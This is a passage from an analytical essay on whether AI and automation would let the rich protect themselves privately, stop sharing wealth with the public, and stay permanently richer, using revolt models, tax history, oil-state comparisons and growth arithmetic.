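A standard model of epidemics shows how the two interact. Let R be the number of people whom each infected person infects when nobody is immune. If nobody changes their behaviour, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, solves:

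z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

If a small household cuts its exposure to a fraction f of normal, its chance of infection is 1 − e^(−f × R × z), where R is the average number of people each early case infects and z is the share of the population eventually infected. When R is 3, z is 94%, so a household with a tenth of normal exposure has a 25% chance of infection.

| R | Chance of infection with no protection | With 90% less exposure | With 99% less exposure |
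|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 25% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 4% | 0.4% |

Public measures that lowered R from 3 to 1.2 would cut the risk for a household with good filters from 25% to 4%. If they pushed R below 1, the outbreak would die out and nearly everyone would be safe. But an owner who could avoid 99% of exposure would have only a 3% risk even if the government did nothing.

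Avoiding that much exposure is difficult. A cook or nurse who goes home every evening can bring the disease back before showing symptoms, so the staff would have to live in the shelter, perhaps with their families. Countries have the same problem at their borders. The United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries on 29 November 2021 to keep out the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Two days later it announced its first case, in someone who had returned from South Africa a week before the ban.

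Some private protection is inexpensive. A reusable mask with good filters costs around $30, so the American government could buy one for every resident for about $10 billion, or roughly 1% of its annual military budget. Vaccines cost more to develop but can protect far more people. Moderna designed its coronavirus vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, though testing and approval took until December. A year later, at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received any dose of a coronavirus vaccine.

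### Why the rich might still choose shelters

Private protection could undermine support for public protection, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a public system of detection and vaccines costs $10 billion, and 1,000 very rich people would each pay up to $50 million for the safety it gives them. The system is worth $50 billion to them in total, but each would rather let the others pay. A $20 million shelter protects its buyer without anyone else's cooperation, so they all buy one, for $20 billion in total. Once they have shelters, each might value the added safety of the public system at only $5 million, or $5 billion in total. That is less than the system costs, so they would no longer fund it even if they could agree to split the bill.

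A shelter protects its owner better than it protects his fortune, which for now depends on healthy workers and customers. Owners may think their fortunes are safer than that because of what happened in the coronavirus pandemic. Forbes estimated the combined wealth of the world's billionaires at $8 trillion in 2020 and $13.1 trillion a year later, although it made the first estimate near the bottom of a stock market crash. But a much deadlier disease could leave their companies without anyone to run them.

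### Protection that excludes, spreads or diverts

A shelter is exclusive protection because it helps only the people inside. It widens the gap in safety between rich and poor without directly making the poor less safe. It harms the poor later if owners who feel safe stop supporting public defences.

A patch in common software or a vaccine that slows an outbreak also protects people who did not pay for it. Such protection narrows the gap in security, but buyers tend to pay for too little of it because most of the benefit goes to others. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt measured this spillover in 1998 for Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so they stole fewer cars overall, and Lojack's buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

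A very large owner gets more of the benefit from shared protection. Google and Amazon run so many computers on Linux that either company might gain enough from fixing its security flaws to justify paying the whole cost. Concentrated wealth can therefore help fund shared protection, as long as the rich use the same software and breathe the same air as everyone else.

Protection can also divert attacks onto other people. Suppose a criminal has a 5% chance of stealing $10 million from a bank, for an average gain of $500,000, and a 30% chance of stealing $100,000 from a small firm, for an average gain of $30,000. If better AI cuts the chance of success at the bank to 0.2%, the average gain there falls to $20,000 and the small firm becomes the better target. Diversion would matter less if AI let criminals attack both at once, but then the small firm would be attacked anyway.

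CSIS's *Who Pays?* argues that AI will probably worsen small firms' position because they lack security resources and may be barred from the most advanced models or unable to afford them. Both AI companies had widened access by October, which makes exclusion less likely than the paper suggests, but small firms would still need staff to use the tools.

Burglary offers some evidence of diversion. Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied a crime wave in Argentina in the late 1990s and found that home robberies rose much more among the poor than among the rich, who could hire guards and install alarms. Street robberies, which money does less to prevent, rose about equally for both. This pattern fits diversion, but the guards and alarms may have prevented robberies without diverting them elsewhere.

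Of the three kinds, diversion increases inequality most, because it makes the rich safer by making others less safe. It also weakens their reason to pay for public defence, unless the diverted attacks reach them through other people. In 2013 hackers used a password stolen from a small heating and refrigeration contractor to enter the network of the American retailer Target, where they stole about 40 million customers' card details. A company that relies on thousands of such suppliers has a selfish reason to help them defend themselves. An owner whose cook could catch a disease at home and bring it to work has a similar reason to help protect the cook.

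## Would the rich still need to share once force and work are automated?

Several writers on AI think that the rich and powerful have shared their wealth mainly because they needed other people's work, taxes and military service, and that they might stop sharing once they no longer need these things. For example, a rich person has a selfish reason to protect his cook's health only while the cook is human. A robot cook cannot catch a disease, demand higher pay or join a rebellion.

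### Three versions of the argument

Dean Ball is mostly concerned with governments. He describes the modern state as the result of long bargaining between the owners of capital, the holders of political power and the people. He worries that automation could leave the people with little or no say, even if elections continued.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the argument to companies in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' power by voting or revolting. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and a technology company offers its engineers free meals because they could work for a competitor. If AI did the engineers' work more cheaply, the company would lose its reason to please them and the government would lose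 a reason to train more of them.

Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler funded by oil does not need productive citizens to tax. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, and its oil will eventually run out. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies as heavily as these two depend on oil, their governments would have less financial reason to invest in people.

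In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that AI could end the mutual dependence between classes. Feudal society was brutally unequal, but a lord needed peasants to grow his food and a steward to run his estate, and custom gave him obligations to them. Carvalho imagines a modern family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays wages and taxes, and spends its profits on food and services. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make more robots, which would grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would need no staff or customers, and the government would have no sales or wages to tax.

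The idea of a self-sufficient family is the weakest part of Carvalho's argument. Such a family would still need chips, which only a few companies can make, and a government can tax land and machines even when nobody sells anything. But Carvalho also suggests that rich families might trade only with one another. Such a group could include chipmakers and power companies, and it would need the public as little as a self-sufficient family would.

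The three accounts differ on how likely this outcome is. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and deliberately describes the worst case. Drago and Laine think incentives lead to this outcome by default, although culture and institutions can resist those incentives. One essay in *The Intelligence Curse* goes further and warns that today's power structures could become permanent.

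The accounts also differ on who would have influence over a government that no longer needed workers. Ball fears that the state could ignore almost everyone. Carvalho expects that a government short of income tax would have to make a deal with AI companies, which would gain power over public spending. Paying taxes would still bring influence over the state, as it does now, but mainly to the owners.

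### When revolt pays

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a precise theory of why elites share. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), a rich elite governs but the poor can threaten to revolt, which may force the elite to accept democracy. Acemoglu's lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), give a simple version of the model.

The rich receive a share θ of all income, and everyone else divides the remaining 1 − θ. If the others revolt, they always win, but the fighting permanently destroys a share μ of what the economy can produce. The winners divide what is left, 1 − μ, and the rich get nothing. Revolt therefore pays when:

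1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ

Suppose total income is 100, the rich receive 60, and a revolt would destroy 40. Citizens have 40 now and would have the remaining 60 after a revolt, so they gain by revolting. The rich can prevent a revolt by giving them 20, if taxation wastes nothing.

But a single payment may not be enough. Citizens can organise only at certain moments, such as during a recession, and they know the rich may stop paying once the danger has passed. Giving everyone the vote is a more believable promise because it lets citizens set taxes in quiet years too. In the model, elites give everyone the vote when they cannot credibly promise enough money and repression would cost them too much.

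Automated police and soldiers would mainly affect the assumption that every revolt succeeds. Acemoglu's lectures do not relax it, but doing so is simple. Let q be the chance that a revolt succeeds, and suppose that rebels who fail get nothing. (Acemoglu uses the same letter for the chance that citizens can organise in a given period.) Revolt then pays when:

q × (1 − μ) > 1 − θ

The more unequal a society is, the more reliable the elite's forces must be to deter revolt. With θ at 0.6 and μ at 0.4, q × 0.6 has to exceed 0.4, so revolt is worthwhile only if its chance of success, q, is above two-thirds. The elite would be safe with forces that defeated one revolt in three. If the rich take 90% of income instead, q × 0.6 only has to exceed 0.1, so a chance above one in six is enough, and the forces would have to defeat five revolts in six.

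The table shows how much the rich would have to give away to make revolt unattractive, again with a total income of 100 and a revolt that destroys 40.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Transfer needed if the rich receive 60 | Transfer needed if the rich receive 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 50 |
| 80% | 8 | 38 |
| 67% | 0 | 30 |
| 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 17% | 0 | 0 |

More effective force would therefore reduce sharing long before it made revolt hopeless. In the more unequal society, cutting the rebels' chance of success from 100% to 50% reduces the transfer from 50 to 20.

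The rich would choose repression over a transfer if it cost them less. When revolt is certain to succeed, buying peace with a transfer costs them a third of their income if they receive 60 and more than half of it if they receive 90. Acemoglu likewise finds that higher inequality makes elites more willing to repress, because a democracy would tax them more. In his model, democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality, since citizens of a fairly equal society have too little to gain from revolt. Cheap robot police would make repression attractive to elites who could not afford it before.

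These thresholds depend on how badly failed rebels do. If failed rebels kept half of their old income, revolt would become worthwhile at a 50% chance of success in the first society and at 9% in the second. An elite with unreliable forces could therefore compensate with harsher punishments. It could also try to make victory worthless by ensuring that data centres and robots stopped working for anyone except their owners. μ could then come close to 1, and revolt would not be worthwhile however likely it was to succeed.

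The model may exaggerate the danger to the rich in a booming economy because it counts every extra unit of income as equally valuable. Suppose AI made an economy of 100 units ten times larger while the share of the rich rose from 60% to 90%. Everyone else's income would rise from 40 to 100 units. Revolt would become more attractive under the formula, but people whose incomes had grown two and a half times may be less willing to risk their lives. The economist Gordon Tullock also pointed out in the 1970s that a person who stays at home during a successful revolt still benefits from it, so many people would let others fight. Elites may therefore be safe with less reliable forces than these numbers suggest.

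### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

If the rich share partly because the state needs soldiers, their taxes should rise when armies grow. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested this in 20 countries. Scheve told Stanford News Service (2016) that top income tax rates never exceeded 10% anywhere before 1914. Countries that raised mass armies for the First World War then adopted top rates above 70%, and rates rose again in the Second World War.

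The increase in the United States, to 77%, was not unusual. Michigan Radio quotes the pair's figures for Canada, which introduced an income tax in 1917 with a top rate of 21.9% and raised it to 72.5% by 1920. France's top rate rose from 2% in 1915 to 50% in 1919. By contrast, top rates barely changed as more people gained the right to vote, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that the vote by itself leads to higher taxes on the rich.

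In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage explain wartime taxes on the rich by what they call compensatory arguments, not simply as a way for the state to secure its soldiers' cooperation. These arguments ask the rich to pay more because the state has favoured them in some other way. In wartime the poor risked their lives while many rich people stayed at home. Scheve and Stasavage's slides for a 2015 talk quote David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, who said in 1914 that men who could not volunteer would not "grudge a fair share of their possessions" while millions risked their lives.

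*Taxing the Rich* attributes the rise and fall of mass armies to changes in military technology. According to a summary by Canadians for Tax Fairness, wars now need fewer soldiers, so the wartime argument for taxing the rich no longer persuades people. Robot armies would weaken it further.

Both the bargaining explanation and the fairness explanation therefore predict less pressure to tax the rich if machines do the fighting. If the rich paid because the state needed soldiers, citizens whom the state does not need cannot make them pay again. But another argument about fairness might replace the soldiers' claim if the rich paid because the public thought it fair. *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of the book in The New Rambler, reports that Scheve and Stasavage expect higher taxes on the rich only if reformers find new compensatory arguments. Reformers could base some on AI, since companies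 trained their models on millions of people's writing and governments have helped these companies with contracts and permits.

The evidence for the fairness explanation is weaker than the evidence that mass armies and high taxes went together. Another review, the Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich*, accepts the correlation but argues that the explanation is supported by only two pieces of evidence, both unconvincing.

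The effect of war was also uneven. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* examines 20 developed economies and finds that those with severe war damage to factories and buildings raised taxes on the rich much less than the others. These countries needed capital to rebuild. France, where much of the fighting took place, fits this pattern with its top rate of 50%. So even governments that had just relied on millions of conscripts raised taxes on the rich less when they needed the rich to invest. Owners of AI companies could make the same case for low taxes as long as governments wanted them to build more data centres.

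The historian Walter Scheidel looked at a much longer period in *The Great Leveler* (2017) and argued that only four kinds of catastrophe have greatly reduced inequality: wars between mass armies, revolutions like those in Russia and China, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. In Japan, the richest 1%'s share of all income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, many surviving workers could demand higher wages.

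Most of these catastrophes reduced inequality because people were valuable as workers or fighters. A robot army would need no conscripts, robot police might stop a revolution, and an epidemic would not raise wages if machines did the work. The collapse of a state could still ruin the rich, because so much of their wealth consists of legal rights. If Scheidel is right, automation would remove most of the forces that have made societies much more equal. Peaceful change has sometimes reduced inequality too, as in much of Latin America in the 2000s, but inequality there had been very high and remained so.

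### Facial recognition and protest in China

China offers some evidence on whether AI already helps governments prevent unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines local governments' purchases of facial recognition technology. The study used 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a global database of news reports, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

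MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* reports that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Government demand for the technology also helped the country's AI firms innovate. Protests against an unpopular government could therefore leave it with better tools of control.

In the revolt condition, cameras lower q because police can find organisers before a protest spreads. But human police still had to make the arrests in the study, so the results concern automated surveillance and are weak evidence about automated force. News reports are also an imperfect measure of unrest in a country with strict censorship. A government that watches people closely may be good at keeping protests out of the news, which would make the cameras look more effective than they were.

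Surveillance had not made Chinese citizens powerless by 2022. In November of that year, people in many cities protested against coronavirus restrictions, despite one of the densest camera networks in the world. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the protests may have had only a small part in the decision, because the virus was already spreading out of control and the restrictions were hurting the economy.

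Drago and Laine expect more capable AI to detect nearly every major threat to a government, and they think cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. In a later essay of *The Intelligence Curse*, they cite research on an ancient precedent, the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze weapons were very effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to equip whole armies. Power then spread to more people, and economic inequality fell.

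AI weapons resemble both metals in some ways. An attack drone that costs about $500 is more like an iron sword, because many people can afford one. But the chips come from very few factories, and only a rich state or company can build millions of armed robots. Citizens with cheap drones might kill some of their rulers but still fail to overthrow them.

### What oil states do with their money

Governments that live on oil vary greatly in how they treat their people, so people's usefulness to their government can't be the only reason it shares wealth with them. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s.

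In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 as public services expanded. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money, they fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, according to Eibl and Hertog.

Eibl and Hertog argue that when rulers such as Oman's are generous to people they do not need, the threat of revolt largely explains it. Rebels in Oman's Dhofar region fought the government from the 1960s to the mid-1970s, and Sultan Qaboos used public spending as well as soldiers to defeat them. Oman is therefore good evidence for Acemoglu's theory, and does little to show that rulers would be generous without such a threat.

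Even so, Oman's services kept improving for decades after the rebels lost. Drago and Laine object that a ruler who buys off his people can always return to repression. Qaboos did not do so on a large scale before his death in 2020, but he may still have worried about unrest. When protests broke out in 2011, he promised 50,000 new jobs.

Norway is a better example of sharing without fear. It has saved its oil money in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy and capable civil service that Norway had before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

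Most of the countries leading in AI, apart from China, were democracies before the technology arrived, so they start out more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. But Norway's government still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its army. Norway's institutions have never had to protect its citizens in an economy that could run without their work.

### Support for people who do not work

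Trammell and Ho think the argument from dependence may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. They see no law of nature that would stop this support from continuing indefinitely.

Trammell and Ho's explanation is that the rich enforce taxes on one another. If one cheats, the others' taxes fund the courts and officials who make him pay. The others keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. This arrangement could last even if nobody feared the poor. Trammell and Ho accept that people might want a stronger guarantee than an understanding among the wealthy, and this is one reason some reformers want to give citizens capital instead of an income.

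The elderly are a weak test of the claim. They vote in large numbers, most paid for their pensions while they worked, and many have working children who would otherwise have to support them. Workers also expect to be old one day. A robot's owner would have no such reason to support a young person who had never had a job.

American benefits suggest that people get more support if they have worked. The average retired worker receives about $2,070 a month from Social Security in 2026. Supplemental Security Income, a programme for poor people who are elderly or disabled, pays a single person at most $994 a month in federal money. The country supports people who have never been able to work, but less generously. Part of the gap reflects contributions that pensioners made, so political power does not explain all of it.

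Foreign aid is a harder test of whether the rich would share without needing to, because most recipients cannot vote in the donor country, work there or overthrow its government. Donor countries in the OECD gave 0.33% of their national income in official aid in 2024. Some of that aid served the donors' own interests, and some paid for refugees inside their borders. People share with those who have no power over them, but far less than with fellow citizens.

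A small share of income could still be worth a lot after a great boom. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger, 0.33% of it would come to about $4,500 a year for every person now alive, enough to end extreme poverty at today's prices. More than 99% of income would not be redistributed, so generosity might keep everyone alive and fairly comfortable without making the world much more equal.

### Votes and quarrels among the rich

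Elites have also shared power because they were divided. In 1866, Britain's Conservatives helped defeat a Liberal bill to give more working men the vote. The next year, a Conservative government passed a more generous bill, which roughly doubled the electorate. Large crowds had demonstrated for reform in London, which supports Acemoglu's account, but the Conservatives also wanted to outmanoeuvre the Liberals.

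Acemoglu discusses several rival explanations of this kind. Lizzeri and Persico argue that giving more people the vote can benefit the elite too, because it discourages politicians from buying support with favours. Galor and Moav suggest that owners accepted a wider franchise because they wanted workers to become more skilled. If work were automated, owners would no longer need skilled workers, but they would still quarrel with one another. If an AI company fell out with a president, each might offer the public money for its votes.

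Statistical research has not settled how much each cause mattered. Aidt and Jensen looked for a link between revolutionary threats and extensions of the vote in Europe, using events in neighbouring countries to separate the threat from a country's own politics. Acemoglu considers the evidence for his theory supportive but far from complete.

Elections may also redistribute less than the rich fear. Acemoglu summarises research, including his own, that finds democracies collect more tax than other governments but have little or no effect on inequality. One possible reason is that democratic governments often spend the money on the middle class.

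Elites may also respond to democracy by spending more on political influence. In another model by Acemoglu and Robinson, the elite spends just enough more to cancel the advantage that democracy gives citizens, so it gets its preferred policies as often as it would without democracy. Its members also spend more when the elite is smaller, because each keeps a larger part of the gain. A handful of AI billionaires would therefore have a stronger reason to pay for influence than thousands of smaller factory owners.

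The result changes if a democracy can limit how much influence money buys. In that version of the model, the elite gets its way less often under democracy than under other governments. Citizens keep some power without having to threaten revolt or withhold their labour. This depends on officials still enforcing the limits against people who might own the police force's robots.

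## Would protected fortunes stay unequal for good?

Even if the rich no longer had to share their wealth and nobody could steal it, they might not stay far richer than everyone else. People who predict permanent inequality often treat three separate claims as one: that the gap between rich and poor stays wide, that the same families stay on top, and that the social order becomes irreversible.

The wealth gap can widen even while the people at the top change. Fewer than one in ten of the people on the first Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, in 1982, were still on the list in 2014, although some had died and left their money to heirs who were on it. Over the same years, the richest Americans' share of the country's wealth grew a great deal. A family can also stay on top for centuries and still lose its position. The Ottoman dynasty ruled for about 600 years, until the Turkish parliament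 abolished the sultanate in 1922.

### Laine's static society

Rudolf Laine, who later co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, argued in a December 2024 essay that AI could make all three claims true. He assumed AI does nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people do.

Laine argues that talent is surprisingly hard to buy at present, because the best people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their work than about pay. The Wright brothers paid for their aeroplane with the profits of a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley, who had far more funding. Laine's modern example is Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which started two years before SpaceX and fell far behind it. That example is weaker, because SpaceX also had substantial funding, including a $1.6 billion contract that NASA gave it in 2008.

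AI would remove the obstacle, because a company could run as many copies of a brilliant AI researcher as its chips allowed, and the copies would do dull work as readily as any other. Anyone with enough money could buy results directly, while people without money would lose their usual ways of getting it. An investor who now needs a founder could instead pay for hundreds of start-ups run entirely by AI. Laine expects human scientists and thinkers to lose most of their influence too. He thinks politics may change least, because voters probably want human politicians and politicians make the rules.

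Laine thinks everyone could be rich in a world that stays unequal. He calculates that if American billionaires' fortunes doubled 16 times, 1% of their wealth would be enough to give every person on Earth $500,000. That would take little more than five years if fortunes doubled every four months. In his best case, the world resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everybody lives well but people matter mainly because of something that they, or someone close to them, did before AGI. In a worse case, a permanent aristocracy holds almost unchecked power.

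Part of this argument is that there is a limit to how far the rich can pull away from one another. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander restates it as the claim that if everyone can hire roughly equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return, and the distribution of wealth stays about where it was when AI took over. Whether it would stay there depends on simple arithmetic.

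### Two fortunes compared

A fortune grows each year by its return, minus what the owner spends, pays in tax and pays for protection. If two fortunes grow at yearly rates g1 and g2, then after t years:

ratio = starting ratio × ((1 + g1) / (1 + g2))^t

If one owner has $100 billion, another has $1 billion, and both fortunes grow by 5% a year, the richer owner stays 100 times as rich for ever. The dollar gap between them grows from $99 billion to about $1.1 trillion in 50 years, because both fortunes grow more than elevenfold.

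If the larger of two fortunes keeps growing one percentage point a year faster than the smaller, the ratio between them doubles in a little over 70 years at ordinary growth rates. If the smaller grows faster by the same margin, the ratio halves in that time.

| Growth of the larger fortune | Growth of the smaller fortune | Years for the ratio to double |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Never |
| 6% | 5% | 73 |
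| 7% | 5% | 37 |
| 30% | 25% | 18 |
| 27% | 15% | 7 |

The formula also shows how hard it would be to catch up by investing alone. If $1 million saved before AGI grew by 30% a year, it would take about 290 years to overtake a $100 billion fortune growing by 25% a year. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 and passed $100 billion 16 years later, in 2020. He did it by building a company and keeping a large part of its shares, which Laine expects to become impossible as a way to catch up.

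### Hammers that hold themselves

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until heavy taxes or a shock such as a war interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

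Their explanation is that capital used to need workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich saved and bought more hammers, the return on each hammer tended to fall, and wages tended to rise because workers had better tools. This limited inequality. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would end this effect. Owners could keep adding machines without running short of workers, and nearly all income would go to capital.

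Trammell and Patel say that inequality would then level off if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same share of income and earned the same return. It would still be very high. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for American wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They suggest that it might settle at 0.95 for incomes. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

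They doubt that people would save equally, and in a fast-growing economy small differences in saving have large effects. If two owners with equal fortunes both earn 30% a year, but one spends a tenth of his income and the other spends half, their fortunes grow by 27% and 15% a year. After seven years, the first owner is twice as rich as the second. At a return of 5%, that would take 36 years.

The rich would probably also earn higher returns than small savers. New firms often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. They note that an American saver could not put xAI directly into a retirement account, whereas the sultan of Oman could buy a stake. Founders and early employees currently receive some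 of the gains and become rich themselves. Once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns, the existing investors would collect those gains as well. AI might narrow the gap in returns by making it cheaper to pool small savings, but Trammell and Patel think it unlikely that the poor would ever earn higher returns than the rich.

Owners' attitudes to risk would also affect who ends up richest. Consider an investment that gains 80% or loses 50% each year with equal probability. Its average return is 15%, but a gain of 80% followed by a loss of 50% leaves 90 cents of every dollar, so an owner who invests everything typically loses about 5% a year. An owner who always keeps three eighths of his money in the investment and the rest in cash typically gains almost 3% a year. The Kelly rule is the formula for finding the share that gives the fastest long-run growth. Trammell and Patel argue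 that, over a very long time, people who invest in roughly this way end up owning nearly everything, provided they also save as much as others and have access to the same investments.

So the winners would be those who start richest, save most, take the right amount of risk and make their heirs do the same. Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, says the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies. Poor countries would mostly stay behind too, because they have caught up until now by using cheap labour more productively, and labour would no longer be worth much.

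Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replies that the conclusion is basic maths given its assumptions, but that several of these are unstated. They include that humans will remain the main owners of capital, that they will keep making sensible decisions about it when machines are far cleverer than they are, and that private property will still be respected however large the claims become. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions whether labour's share of income would fall to zero and whether a worldwide tax on capital is the only remedy. If customers kept paying a lot for human teachers, athletes or priests, some of the owners' money would go to workers.

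Mowshowitz also asks why the gap should matter if everyone is rich. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. Inequality worries him because wealth turns into power, so he is more concerned about who makes the rules than about who owns more.

### What protection and taxes do to the ratio

Protection makes fortunes grow at different rates, as some other costs do, because it costs less per dollar of wealth for a very large fortune. Zuckerberg's security, for example, costs a tiny fraction of his stake in Meta. Suppose adequate protection costs $20 million a year for anyone rich enough to be a target, and fortunes of $100 billion and $1 billion would otherwise both grow by 5%. After paying for protection, the larger fortune would grow by 4.98% in the first year and the smaller one by 3%.

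The ratio between the two fortunes then depends on whether the price of protection rises. If the price stays at $20 million a year, the ratio rises from 100 towards 166 and levels off, because the fee becomes negligible for both owners. An owner with less than $400 million would eventually lose everything, because the fee would exceed the growth of his fortune. But if attackers got richer as well, the price of keeping them out might also rise by 5% a year. The owner of $1 billion would then run out of money after about 52 years, when the owner of $100 billion would have only about 1% less than if he had paid nothing.

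These numbers are invented and leave out costs that rise with wealth. Larger owners attract more attackers and have more sites to defend. Smaller owners could also share a security company or depend on the police. But if private protection replaced public protection and most of its cost was fixed, the very rich would pull further ahead of the merely rich without taking anything from them.

A wealth tax can offset the larger fortune's faster growth. If the larger fortune grows by 6% a year and the smaller one by 5%, an annual tax of about 1% on the larger fortune alone keeps their ratio constant, and a 2% tax halves it in a little over 70 years. If they grow by 30% and 25%, keeping the ratio constant requires a tax of about 4%. Taxing both at the same rate doesn't affect their ratio, but people with no fortune gain if the government shares out the money.

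The tax has to continue for as long as some fortunes grow faster than others. California's Proposition 40 would have taken 5% of a fortune once. If the owner's remaining fortune had then grown by 6% a year and an untaxed neighbour's by 5%, the owner would have regained his old lead in less than six years. If the rates had been 30% and 25%, he would have regained it in about 16 months.

Alexander thinks governments would quite likely step in. Voters who tolerate great fortunes while the economy needs entrepreneurs may feel differently when the rich no longer work and never die. Taxes high enough to push the return on capital (Piketty's r) below the economy's growth rate (g) would shrink every fortune's share of the economy and, he argues, eventually make everyone equal.

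Such a tax would be hard to collect from people who can move their capital, and fast growth would make moving it easier. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts in two countries who reacts to a tax in one by putting all new investment in the other. The untaxed country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the taxed one after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Alexander also assumes that voters still control the government, and the forecast fails if governments no longer have to care whether people would gain from a revolt.

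### Heirs and gifts

Families used to break up fortunes by dividing them among their children. An owner with four children leaves each a quarter, and if each of those children also has four, each grandchild gets a sixteenth. Compared with always having one heir, dividing a fortune in four every 30 years reduces each branch's wealth as much as an annual wealth tax of about 4.5%. That is enough to cancel the advantage of growing by 30% a year instead of 25%.

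Alexander nevertheless expects this to matter little. Some plutocrats might use artificial wombs and robot nannies to have thousands of children, but others would keep their fortunes whole, so the largest fortunes would not shrink even though the average would. People who stopped ageing might also never leave an inheritance.

An heir can also waste the money. Today he or his children might earn some of it back by working, but in a fully automated economy they could not. Trammell and Patel therefore expect families to put more of their wealth into trusts that forbid heirs to spend it quickly. Trammell also discusses the growing importance of dynasties in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview about the essay. Such restrictions on heirs have a poor record of lasting forever. For centuries English landowners used a legal device called the fee tail to keep estates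 undivided and stop heirs from selling them, but it depended on the state to enforce it, and most Western countries abolished it in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

Giving money away reduces a family's wealth but doesn't always disperse control of it. Bill Gates announced in 2025 that he would give away nearly all of his fortune within 20 years, but a foundation set up to last could keep growing. American foundations generally have to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, so one that earned 30% could still grow by about 25% a year. After a century of such growth, the trustees of a few old charities might control more wealth than any family.

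Alexander suggests that the widest gap might be between generations rather than between today's rich and poor. He imagines that money grows a thousandfold in the year after superhuman AI arrives, and that everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who saves half of it has $25 million a year later, and someone who started with $1 billion has $1 trillion. The billionaire is still 40,000 times as rich as the saver. But a child born centuries later, with only the basic income, would be far poorer than the eight billion people who had been collecting returns since before the boom, including ordinary savers.

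### New kinds of capital

The arithmetic so far assumes that old wealth can always buy a fair share of whatever becomes valuable next. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge disputes that people could live indefinitely as rentiers, contributing almost nothing while collecting the profits of an AI-run economy. Jan Kulveit, an AI risk researcher, summarises the argument in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay: rapid technical change creates new forms of capital, investors do not know enough to buy into all of them in time, and AI systems will know more than their human owners.

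Something like this happened to Britain's landed aristocracy. It was the richest group in the country for most of the nineteenth century, and nobody confiscated its estates. But railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain, and the price of wheat fell by more than half between the early 1870s and 1894. Meanwhile other people were making fortunes in industry, shipping and finance. Many aristocrats eventually sold their land.

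An owner can fall behind in this way even while he gets richer. Suppose he owns 1% of all the world's companies, and their total value doubles in ten years. Over the same decade, new companies that he doesn't own grow to be worth nine times as much as the old ones. His wealth has doubled, but his share of the total has dropped from 1% to 0.1%.

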